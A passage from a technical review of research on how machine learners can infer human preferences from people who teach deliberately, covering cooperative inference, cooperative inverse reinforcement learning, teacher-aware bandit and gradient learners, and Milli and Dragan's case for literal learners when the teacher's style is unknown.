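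The condition is strict, and occasional slips break it. Suppose the walker strays onto forbidden grass once in every hundred walks. A second pairing is now possible, though unlikely, and after a walk on the pavement the learner's belief that grass is forbidden settles at about 91%, still well above the literal learner's 66%. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves that the recursion settles for any finite table of hypotheses and demonstrations, and that a small enough change in the starting table changes the result only slightly. The effect need not be proportional, however, and here a 1% slip rate lowers the belief by nine percentage points. The proof covers a teacher and learner who start from slightly different tables and both reason to the end, but not a walker who isn't thinking about the learner at all. *A mathematical theory of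 cooperative communication* (2019) extends the method to arbitrary priors by treating it as a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible.

Shafto and colleagues also tested their model on 73 students with a game about rectangles. Students acting as teachers saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help someone guess it. Of the points they marked inside the rectangle, 87% were in the corners, after adjusting for area. Almost all the outside points were close to the edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

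The two strategies support each other. If the learner assumes that the points are at opposite corners, only one rectangle fits, which gives the teacher a reason to use the corners. In the learning task, a program generated the points, so the students drew the stronger conclusion only because the experimenters had told them that the points came from a teacher.

### A reward that only the human knows

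In cooperative inference, both sides succeed if the learner ends up with the right belief. Someone who trains a robot usually cares more about what it does afterwards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes training a robot as a game between a human and the robot. The reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on the situation s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and the human's preferences θ. Both players receive the same reward and can see the situation and each other's actions, but only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a prior over it.

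The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, because they get more reward when the robot is better informed. The robot also doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it infers that she wants coffee in the morning, it should help her get coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

A small example shows when teaching is worthwhile. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. A literal human makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on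 her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

This helps her even if the robot is a literal learner, which wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 but still makes the right things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that a demonstration is just a good performance of the task.

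They tested this in simulation. A program in the human's role steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward from a random starting point. One version of the program went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. The other visited several valuable areas, choosing a path whose mix of features resembled what the robot would expect on average from someone with those preferences. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot learned more from the second version, even though its standard learning algorithm assumed the human was simply pursuing reward, not teaching. The robot did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the program's choices. It learned nothing when it assumed the choices were pure noise, and if it assumed near-perfect play, the program couldn't signal its preferences because many different preferences would have led to the same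 path.

Finding the best pair of strategies is difficult in general, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. Here only θ is hidden from the robot, so the human can work out what the robot believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one best pair of strategies depends only on the current situation and the robot's belief about θ. The designer can find it by solving a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator who gives both players their strategies in advance. This planning problem is still hard to solve, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real human to follow her half of the plan.

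### A robot in a simulated kitchen

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly rational human in this game with one who makes mistakes. She chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where β measures how rational she is and Q is the reward the team can expect after that action. Q accounts for how her action will change the robot's belief. The robot uses her choice probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected Q. Each side's calculation depends on the other's, so the method solves for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

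In one scenario, the human wants soup and the robot thinks she wants salad. Of the two, only salad needs spinach. She waits on her second turn, and the teacher-aware robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. The human also waits when the robot is literal, but the literal robot fails to infer the recipe.

With four possible recipes, the team's chance of cooking the right one was:

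| Human's rationality | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and teacher-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Every human in these tests was simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so the figures show the gain when the model is right. They also don't separate the effect of a better teacher from that of a better learner, because both change between the columns. The paper's evidence from people is indirect, because Fisac and colleagues base their simulated human on the teaching model that Shafto and colleagues had tested with students.

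They also describe a problem that better planning can't solve. Suppose the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours works, but so does the reverse if both sides expect it. If neither side has a reason to connect a button with an object, the recursion leaves the odds even. It can strengthen a difference that already exists in literal behaviour, as on the lawn, but it can't create one. People usually settle on the pairing they find obvious, and a robot would need some way to know which one that is.

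Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, tested a similar recursion with people as both designers and observers. Sixty participants placed identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze, knowing which door each key opened. Fifty others saw the most common placements and judged which key fitted which door. A literal designer would put a key wherever it saved the most walking, while a pedagogic one would also try to make clear which door it opened. The pedagogic model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with people's placements, compared with 0.32 for the literal model's.

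The gap was much smaller for the people interpreting the placements, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91. A literal reader who matches keys to nearby doors is usually right, and only gets stuck when a key is equally far from two doors. In those cases people often had a firm opinion, and tended to rule out the door for which a clearer tray had been available. Ying and colleagues chose each model's settings to fit the same answers on which they scored it, so these correlations may be somewhat inflated. Even so, a literal model seems to describe people less well as teachers than as learners.

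### Assistance in one round

The kitchen method is too slow for a robot that must respond to a person in real time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of tasks in which four steps like those at the start of this section are enough. It also shows that a literal robot can be impossible to correct in such tasks, however clearly the person acts.

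Suppose there are two possible goals, and the robot gives the human's true goal a prior probability b. She takes an action that is among the k best actions for that goal, and also among the m best for the other one. Even if the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake, its belief in the true goal can't rise above

m · b / (m · b + k · (1 − b)).

In the lawn example, only the pavement is right if grass is forbidden (k = 1), and both surfaces are fine if it is allowed (m = 2). When b = 1/2, the limit is 2/3, which is the literal learner's belief that grass is forbidden. The limit exists because a literal walker might have taken the pavement even if grass were allowed.

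Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a building task to show the harm this can do. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The human wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants A, but the robot assigns A a probability of only 0.2. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief in A rises to 1/3. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top, A becomes impossible. Neither move gets her the shape she wants, and the same is true whenever the robot's prior for A is below 1/3.

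The way out is for the human to consider how a literal robot would respond to each move, and for the real robot to know that she does. She pictures a robot that usually takes the action it thinks best but sometimes takes the other. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. With the robot's prior for A at 0.2 and a moderate amount of noise in its choices, her moves are worth:

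| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she were building alone, either move would be equally good for B. With the literal robot helping, the top is better because it makes the robot certain that she wants B, whereas a block at the side leaves some chance that the robot will try to build A. A human who reasons this way and always picks the better move places the block at the side for A and on top for B. A robot that expects this can tell which shape she wants from a single block, starting from any prior that doesn't rule out either shape.

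Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible strategies for the whole task under two conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and the team must earn as much reward by using them as it would if the robot knew the goal from the start. The blocks task meets both conditions. The paperclip game doesn't, because θ can take any value between 0 and 1 while the human has only three actions, and she sometimes gives up a little reward to make her goal clear. The human also has to notice a difference that may be tiny. As the error rate of the literal robot she pictures approaches zero, so does the advantage of the top for B, and she has to choose ever more precisely to act on it.

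The results are calculations, with no human participants, and they depend on the human signalling on purpose. If the prior of 0.2 for A is accurate, the literal robot always builds B and is wrong 20% of the time. The teacher-aware robot is never wrong with a pedagogic human. But a literal human who wants B will put her block at the side half the time, and the teacher-aware robot will then build A, so with literal humans it is wrong 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of objection by arguing that the teacher-aware robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Someone who has seen it build the wrong shape can put her block on top next time, whereas a person who wants A from the literal robot has nothing else to try.

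## Learning faster from a teacher's answers and examples

The learners on the lawn and in the blocks task had to act after seeing a single move, but most training takes many rounds, and a teacher's input in one round can affect what the learner asks or does in the next. A teacher who understands this can use her answers to steer the learner's questions, and a learner that accounts for her steering can learn more from each answer.

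### A learner that asks and a teacher that answers

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, studied a kind of learner known as a bandit, after the slot machine. It repeatedly picks one of several options, gets a reward of 0 or 1, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. A search program could work this way by showing someone one word at a time and asking whether it is relevant to what she wants. Each round has three steps:

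1. The learner draws a set of weights θ at random from its current beliefs. It assumes that an option with features x gets a "yes" with probability σ(x · θ), where σ converts any number into a probability.
2. It asks about the option that would be best if those weights were right. This method, Thompson sampling, makes it try uncertain options as well as ones that have done well.
3. The teacher says yes or no, and the learner updates its beliefs about θ. Because all options share the same weights, it also learns something about similar options.

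A literal teacher considers each question in isolation. A pedagogic teacher knows the true weights and how the learner chooses its questions, so she can predict how each answer would affect what it asks later. Peltola and colleagues treat her task as a planning problem. The situation is the history of questions and answers, her actions are "yes" and "no", and her reward is the value of the options that the learner asks about next.

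A teacher's best answer is sometimes false. In one example, ten options lie along a line with two peaks of good options, the higher one on the right. The learner first asks about the sixth option, which has only a 6% chance of a yes. A literal teacher will almost certainly say no, but the pedagogic teacher should say yes, because this makes the learner more likely to try an option near the higher peak next.

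False answers can also help a classifier. In a test on white wine data, a program started with two labelled wines and asked about whichever of 2,000 others it was least sure of. With a teacher who could give wrong labels when they would help, it needed about 20 labels to come close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on all 2,000. The program took every label literally, so this gain came entirely from the teacher.

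### What the learner can infer from an answer

A teacher-aware learner uses a different likelihood in Bayes' rule:

P(yes | θ) = exp(β · Q(yes; θ)) / [exp(β · Q(yes; θ)) + exp(β · Q(no; θ))].

Q(yes; θ) is the reward the teacher could expect after saying yes if the true weights were θ. β is the same rationality parameter as in the simulated kitchen. Here it measures how reliably she gives the better answer. She pictures a literal learner, as in the recursion described earlier.

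If the teacher plans only one question ahead, Q is the average value of the option that the learner would ask about next. The option in the current question drops out of the formula because the learner has already asked about it, whatever she answers. The learner therefore takes a "yes" to mean that she prefers the questions that would follow it to those that would follow a "no".

Suppose there are only two options, A and B, which have no features in common. A pedagogic teacher wants the learner to keep choosing the better one, so she says yes to that one and no to the other. If she never makes a mistake, a single "yes" to A shows that A is better, even though the learner has never asked about B. A literal learner would treat the same answer as evidence about A alone. If it started out thinking each option's chance of a yes was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it would now give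 A a 2/3 chance of being better. Eight yeses in a row would raise that only to 90%.

Now suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the learner starts with even odds. After a "yes" to A, the probability that A is better is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

If she then says no to B, the probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 98.8%. If she says yes to B instead, the two answers cancel out and the probability returns to 50%.

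Her error rate under the formula depends on the difference between the two Q values. She is right 90% of the time when β multiplied by that difference is about 2.2, and she does little better than chance when both answers lead to equally good questions. Her answers in this example show only which option is better, not how good either one is.

### Every pairing of teacher and learner

Peltola and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated word search. In each of 100 runs, they drew 100 words from a set of 10,000 and made one of them the target. The learner then asked 30 questions. With their settings, a literal teacher said yes to the target about 98% of the time, but to an unrelated word less than 2% of the time. Early on, this teacher would therefore have said no to almost everything, and the learner would have learned little about where to look.

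They also built a learner that doesn't assume one kind of teacher. It uses a mixture of the two likelihoods,

P(answer) = (1 − α) · P_literal(answer) + α · P_pedagogic(answer),

and infers the weight α along with θ. At first it treats every value of α as equally likely. Suppose it later has a good idea of the true weights, and the teacher says yes to an option with a 6% chance of a literal yes. If a pedagogic teacher would say yes 90% of the time, this answer is 15 times more likely to come from her, so α should rise. The learner applies the mixture to every answer separately, which also allows for a teacher who steers only some of the time.

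| | Literal learner | Learner that expects a pedagogic teacher | Learner with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher | Baseline | Much worse than baseline | About the same as baseline |
| Pedagogic teacher | Much better than baseline | Better still | About as good as the learner to its left |

The gains are large, but a learner also loses a lot when it expects a literal teacher to plan her answers, because it takes her honest "no" to an irrelevant word as advice about where to look next. The mixture avoided most of this loss and gave up little in return, though the next section describes evidence that mixtures are not a reliable solution.

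These results are close to a best case for modelling the teacher, because the simulated pedagogic teacher followed the learner's formula exactly and the learner knew her β. Performance fell sharply when Peltola and colleagues made her much less reliable, even though the learner knew this. When more words were relevant, ordinary answers were more informative and steering a literal learner helped less.

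Teacher-learner pairs that planned three or four questions ahead did better than pairs that planned one ahead. But the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of questions planned, so the learner had to approximate them by averaging over the questions that might come next. Peltola and colleagues doubted that people could predict such a system many steps ahead, and mostly kept to planning one question ahead.

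### People who answer strategically

The same researchers then tested the mixture with ten university students and researchers, using the guessing game that Çelikok and colleagues also describe. In each of 20 rounds, a participant helped the program find a target word by answering up to 15 questions about whether a word was relevant to the target. Participants did this once with the mixture learner and once with a literal learner, without knowing which was which. The mixture learner collected more reward on average, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions.

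The study was small, and the task was made easier by having the program choose from the same 20 words every time. A program that never repeated a question would have reached the target within 15 questions in three rounds out of four. The result also doesn't show that people planned their answers as the formula assumes. They might have said yes to any word that was closer to the target than the previous one, and the mixture may simply have handled such answers better.

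*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence of planning. In the study, 21 people helped a program find the highest point of a curve that only the people could see. The program asked for the curve's height at one place after another, and people could answer with any number. They often exaggerated to draw the program towards the peak or push it away from a lower one. The program found high points faster with these answers than with true ones, even though it treated every answer as true.

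Most of these participants had a technical background, and the screen showed them the program's current estimate of the curve and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without this display, people steered much worse. The word-search participants answered in a plain text terminal, so they may have planned less than the teacher model assumed.

People also adapt their answers when nobody has asked them to teach. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about its algorithm. Participants told that it mainly relied on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly relied on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behaviour on their usual platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many similar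 ones. A literal learner would treat that as a lack of interest. A teacher-aware learner could do better, but only if it accurately modelled what the person believed about the algorithm.

The pedagogic teacher in the word search knew exactly what the learner believed, but a person has to guess. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) simulates a teacher who infers the learner's beliefs from its questions. In its example, a car website asks a customer to choose between pairs of prices, and wrongly believes that she probably wants a cheap car. She looks for the belief that would make the website's questions most informative, and after five questions she has a good estimate of what it believes. She then teaches by comparing the price the website expects her to want with the one she actually wants. A teacher who hadn't worked out the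 mistake would compare two prices close to the one she wants. Keurulainen and colleagues have not tested whether people reason this way.

### When the teacher chooses the examples

A yes-or-no answer to a question the learner chose gives at most one bit of information on average, enough to rule out half of the learner's hypotheses. As in the cut-off exercise, a teacher who chooses the examples herself can do better. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, the teacher shows the learner two behaviours and says which is better. Because she knows the answer in advance, she can choose a pair that rules out three-quarters of the hypotheses, or two bits of information. In simulation, a learner with a perfectly informed teacher needed about half as many rounds as one that chose its own pairs. This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing one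 another's lessons, because they repeated things the learner already knew.

That learner treats each pair as a plain fact. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built one that also learns from the teacher's choice of example. The recursion described earlier compares a finite list of hypotheses, which doesn't work for something like the weights of a classifier, since they can take any value. Their learner instead keeps one current estimate, ν, and improves it by gradient descent. For each example it calculates the gradient g, the direction in which its error grows fastest, and moves ν a small step the opposite way. A round of teaching has four steps:

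1. The teacher and the learner receive the same 20 random examples.
2. The learner reports its current prediction for each one, so that the teacher can follow its progress.
3. The teacher picks the example that she thinks would help a literal learner most.
4. The learner updates its estimate:

ν_new = ν − η · g(chosen) − 2βη² · [g(chosen) − ḡ].

Here η is the learning rate, and ḡ is the average gradient over all 20 examples, weighted by how likely the learner thinks the teacher was to choose each one. As before, β measures how reliably the teacher picks the most helpful example. The first two terms are the literal learner's update. The last term moves the estimate further in the direction that sets the chosen example apart from the others. In practice, the learner takes the literal step first and calculates the last term from the updated estimate.

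Suppose the learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin. The true slope is 1 and its current estimate is 0. There are only two examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2), the error is half the squared difference, η is 0.1 and β is 10. A helpful teacher picks (2, 2), because it moves a literal learner further towards the truth. The new estimates are:

| Example given | Literal learner | Teacher-aware learner |
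|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| (1, 1) | 0.10 | −0.05 |

When the teacher picks (2, 2), the teacher-aware learner gets closer to the true slope. When the teacher picks (1, 1), the learner infers that a teacher trying to teach a steep slope would have picked the other example, so it moves away from the true slope. If the teacher picked at random, both learners would end up at about 0.25 on average, but the teacher-aware learner's results would vary much more.

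### How much the guarantee promises

Yuan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their learner makes at least as much progress in a round as a literal learner given the same example. The model must be linear in its features and have a convex error function, which has no false low points where learning could get stuck. After its literal step, the learner must rank the teacher's chosen example as the most helpful. That example must also point it closer to the target than the runner-up would, and β must be large enough.

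A second result shows that, over the whole of training, the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly than the literal one, up to a small error. This requires each batch to represent the full data well and the error to change smoothly between similar examples. It also requires that, of two learners given the best available example, the one that starts a round closer to the target also finishes it closer.

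The condition on β weakens this guarantee. As β grows, the learner becomes certain that the teacher would have picked the example she did, so her choice provides no new information and the last term shrinks to zero. The proof therefore shows that a small enough correction does no harm, but not how much faster the learner will be. For their experiments, Yuan and colleagues searched for the largest β that still left the learner some doubt about the choice.

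### Results with machine and human teachers

When the teacher was a program, the teacher-aware learner learned much faster than a literal learner with the same teacher. The tasks included regression, classifying photographs, simplifying equations and inferring the rewards on a grid. The teacher-aware learner settled within 2,000 rounds, while the literal learner made limited progress on most tasks. It kept a clear advantage even when it compared the chosen example with only one of the others. Seeing more data did not alone explain the advantage, since a literal learner that used all 20 examples did about as well as one that used a single random example.

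The size of the gain is harder to judge, because a literal learner with a higher learning rate might have closed some of the gap. Every learner had a learning rate of 0.001, but β was around 10,000, which makes the multiplier on the last term about 0.02, or 20 times the learning rate.

In another test the teacher always picked the least helpful example. A literal learner barely improved, while one that knew about this habit and used a negative β still learned well. So even an unhelpful teacher's choices can be informative if the learner knows how she makes them.

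In the human test, 20 university students taught a learner the rewards on a grid of 25 tiles. In each round, they saw the learner's current estimate of the rewards and ten arrows, each showing a good move from one tile, and picked the arrow they thought would help the learner most. Each student taught both kinds of learner on five maps, and the teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every measure (p < 0.01). It learned less from people than from the program whose behaviour it assumed. When the teacher picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner had no advantage and its results varied much more, as in the slope example.

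The students' choices were therefore regular enough for a rough teacher model to be useful. But the interface gave the learner a complete list of the arrows the students had passed over, which most teaching doesn't provide. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* points out that the update needs labelled alternatives. When someone corrects a few spots in an image, the parts she leaves alone generally have no labels.

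### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 20-student study. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022) includes it in a broader theory and adds an experiment with a game in which robot scouts propose moves and infer a person's priorities from which ones she accepts. The groups differed in how much the robots explained, so the experiment doesn't compare a teacher-aware learner with a literal one.

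Recent studies have mostly looked at the teacher's side, apart from work on language models taught by critique, which a later section covers. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025) simulated a teacher with three groups of 30 students, who could each observe only some features of a concept. Across 100 runs, once the teacher had enough experience, teaching was most efficient when the students asked questions and the teacher learned what each group could see. The students' questions also filled gaps that the teacher had left by stopping too early, but a teacher who kept going filled them too. The students had no model of the teacher, so the study shows only the value of adapting to learners and letting them ask questions.

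A learner may also be able to do most of its reasoning about the teacher in advance. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) built a system that guesses a user's intended text pattern from examples that match it. In a simple case with four patterns and four possible strings, the user gives "01", which fits both "zeros and then exactly one 1" and "zeros and then any number of 1s". A literal learner gives each a probability of 50%. A teacher-aware learner gives the first 74%, because a user who wanted the second could have shown "00", which fits no other pattern.

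This calculation is too slow for live use when there are many patterns. Pu and colleagues therefore ran it beforehand on simulated users and condensed the results into one fixed ranking of all the patterns. The finished system finds the patterns that fit the user's examples and suggests the highest-ranked one. In a test with eight people, it found the right pattern 94% of the time, compared with 66% for a literal learner.

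Pu and colleagues prove that, for a single example, some fixed ranking always orders the patterns the same way as the full calculation. A literal learner whose initial preferences match that ranking would then make the same guess as a teacher-aware one. With several examples, the fixed ranking is only an approximation, because the best order can depend on which examples the user gave.

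## Choosing a reading when the teacher is unknown

The teacher-aware learners in the last two sections gained most from teachers who behaved as the learners assumed. A designer rarely knows in advance whether the people who will train a machine teach that way, or whether any of them always does. Milli and Dragan argue that a literal learner is the safer choice given this uncertainty. They support this with a short proof and with data from people, and the data were even less favourable to the teacher-aware learner than the proof.

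### Ranking the four pairs

Let U(T, L) be the payoff that a teacher T and a learner L achieve together. It can be the reward the learner earns after its training, or the accuracy of its conclusions. As before, T₀ and L₀ are the literal teacher and learner, T₁ is the pedagogic teacher, and L₁ is the teacher-aware learner. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(T₁, L₁) ≥ U(T₁, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₁).

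Each inequality takes one line:

1. U(T₁, L₁) ≥ U(T₁, L₀), because L₁ is the best response to T₁, so no other learner does better with her.
2. U(T₁, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₀), because T₁ adapts her teaching to L₀ and does at least as well with it as T₀ does.
3. U(T₀, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₁), because L₀ is the best response to T₀.

The proof assumes that teacher and learner share one payoff, and that each learner responds optimally to the teacher it expects. The teacher only has to make what Milli and Dragan call an improving response, which means that her attempt to teach the literal learner leaves the pair no worse off than if she hadn't tried.

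The two mismatched pairs differ because of the second line. A pedagogic teacher paired with a literal learner has adapted her teaching to exactly that learner, even though the learner has the wrong model of her. When a literal teacher is paired with a teacher-aware learner, the learner has adapted to a pedagogic teacher instead of the literal one it has.

The literal learner therefore has the better worst case. A designer who cares about the average needs to know more. If a share p of teachers is pedagogic, the teacher-aware learner does better on average when

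p > F / (F + G),

where F = U(T₀, L₀) − U(T₀, L₁) is what it loses with a literal teacher, and G = U(T₁, L₁) − U(T₁, L₀) is what it gains with a pedagogic one. The proof guarantees only that neither number is negative. On the lawn, F was half of G, which is why the teacher-aware learner came out ahead once a third of walkers were pedagogic.

Real teachers can also break the assumptions. Someone who exaggerates an example to offset a learner's shrinkage makes the learner's estimate worse if the learner doesn't shrink its estimates. L₁ is the best response only to the pedagogic teacher in the formula, so the first inequality may not hold if people who try to teach do something else.

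### Demonstrations from 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested both learners on paths that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Some of these people were doing a task on a grid of coloured tiles, and others were demonstrating it to a partner. Each of three colours could be safe or costly, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Given a demonstration, each learner selected the reward function to which it assigned the highest probability. Both learners used the settings that had best matched people's behaviour in a follow-up study by Ho's group.

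As the proof predicts, the teacher-aware learner did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But when people were trying to teach, the literal learner did at least as well as the teacher-aware one. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the literal learner is better with such people, but stronger evidence against the large advantage that the teacher-aware learner should have had. The teacher-aware learner had that advantage with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic formula.

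One explanation is that many people who try to teach don't do it the way the pedagogic formula describes. Milli and Dragan checked which formula fitted each person better. The literal formula fitted 89.7% of those who were only doing the task better, but the pedagogic formula fitted only 70.0% of those who were teaching better. When they simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest only did the task, the teacher-aware learner's accuracy fell ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The drop implies that the teacher-aware learner was right about only two thirds of the simulated people who weren't teaching.

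People may also switch between teaching and doing within a path. Milli and Dragan modelled this with a probability α that each move comes from the pedagogic formula rather than the literal one. The best-fitting α for the group as a whole was 0.5, but individuals' values tended to cluster at two levels, so the average described few of them well. In simulation, the teacher-aware learner was right 97% of the time when every simulated person had an α of 0.5, and 90% when each had the value fitted to a real person.

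Even at 90%, the teacher-aware learner would have beaten the literal learner in these simulations. It didn't do so with real people, so the mixture of teaching and doing explains only part of the shortfall. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown ways in which people depart from the formula. They regard the literal learner's tolerance of these departures as the best reason to choose it.

### Better prediction, worse inference

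A more accurate teacher model does not always improve the learner's guesses about the reward. When Milli and Dragan gave the teacher-aware learner the half-and-half mixture, its guesses did not improve, even though the mixture predicted people's moves far better than either formula alone. They use a small example to show how this can happen.

Suppose a person has goal A or goal B and can go left, straight on or right. The learner considers the two goals equally likely. It has nine past observations and two candidate models, which differ only in what they predict for goal B:

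| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with goal A | 2 times | 1 time | 0 times |
| Observed with goal B | 0 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Both models, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 gives the nine moves a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model 2 gives them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so Model 1 predicts the behaviour better by this measure, with a probability four times as high.

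To compare the models at inferring goals, the learner applies Bayes' rule to each move and multiplies the probabilities it gives to the true goals. Left always means A and right always means B under both models, so only the three moves straight on matter. Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after such a move, and scores (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives A 1/3 and B 2/3. Since the goal was A once and B twice, it scores (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148. Model 2 therefore predicts worse and infers better. (Milli and Dragan's text has an exponent of 3 in the last product. That is a misprint, and would reverse the result.)

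The example depends on a second error, in the learner's prior, which ignores that B came up twice as often as A. Model 1 reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, while Model 2 overstates how often people with goal B go straight on, which happens to offset the error in the prior. If the learner started with odds of two to one for B, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. A designer who finds that a better teacher model leads to worse conclusions should check the prior too.

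Even when the prior is right, one imperfect model can predict behaviour better than another but infer the goal less well. This can happen because prediction scores also count details that have nothing to do with the goal, such as which of two equally good routes someone prefers. Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the model that infers best, though this is harder to calculate because the probability of each goal depends on what the model predicts for all the other goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a related approach and learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards the designer already knows.

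### Why a mixture helped in one study and not the other

The bandit learner of Peltola and colleagues also mixed a literal and a pedagogic teacher model, and there the mixture prevented most of the damage from a wrong assumption. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Word search | Coloured tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Simulations that followed one of the two formulas, then ten people | 60 people |
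| Input | "Yes" or "no" to the learner's question | A path of many moves |
| Mixing weight | Inferred from each teacher's answers | One fixed value for everyone |
| After a mistake | The learner asks another question | The learner has made its final guess |

The first difference is probably the most important. In the simulated word search, one of the two formulas was always exactly right, and the learner only had to find out which. On the grid, both formulas were wrong about people in unknown ways, and a blend of the two can still fail to predict behaviour that neither predicts alone.

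The type of input matters for a similar reason. A person who answers yes or no can depart from the formula only by giving the other answer, and a learner can allow for that with an error rate. A person who traces a path can depart from it in many ways, such as hesitating, circling or wandering off. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a framework for modelling how people teach robots, cites evidence that the mismatch between human teaching and robot learning is systematic rather than random, which an error rate would not capture.

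The baselines also differed. A literal teacher's answers in the word search were mostly uninformative, whereas a learner can infer a fair amount even from an ordinary walk across coloured tiles. The ten people in the word search never used a purely teacher-aware learner, so their results don't show that mixing helped such a learner cope with real people's habits. Testing whether the fixed weight was the cause would require an experiment on the grid with a separate weight for each person.

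### How much a wrong model of the person costs

A literal learner also makes assumptions, usually that people pick better actions more often and that it knows how they weigh the future. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how wrong a learner's conclusions can be when such assumptions are slightly inaccurate.

In the worst case, a learner can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still be completely wrong about their preferences. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose preference θ is near 0 likes low numbers, and someone whose θ is near 1 likes high ones. A learner that sees the number 0.9 concludes that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ almost at 0 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick a number in one tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval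 is a trillionth wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in 1,500 tries, so a model that leaves out the quirk predicts their choices almost perfectly. Yet anyone who picks a number in that interval almost certainly has a θ near 0, the opposite of what the learner concludes.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. They also prove a more hopeful result. Under a condition on how choices depend on preferences,

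average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices and c measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition means roughly that as one option gets more rewarding, an action that has lost appeal never regains it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should not switch her to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task that doesn't.

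This bound is compatible with the example of the two models because it only limits how large the error can be. Within that limit, a model that predicts better can still infer worse. The limit can also be very high. Hong and colleagues derive an upper bound on D for a learner that has the wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, that bound is about 9, although even a model that gave all five actions equal probability could never have a D above 1.6.

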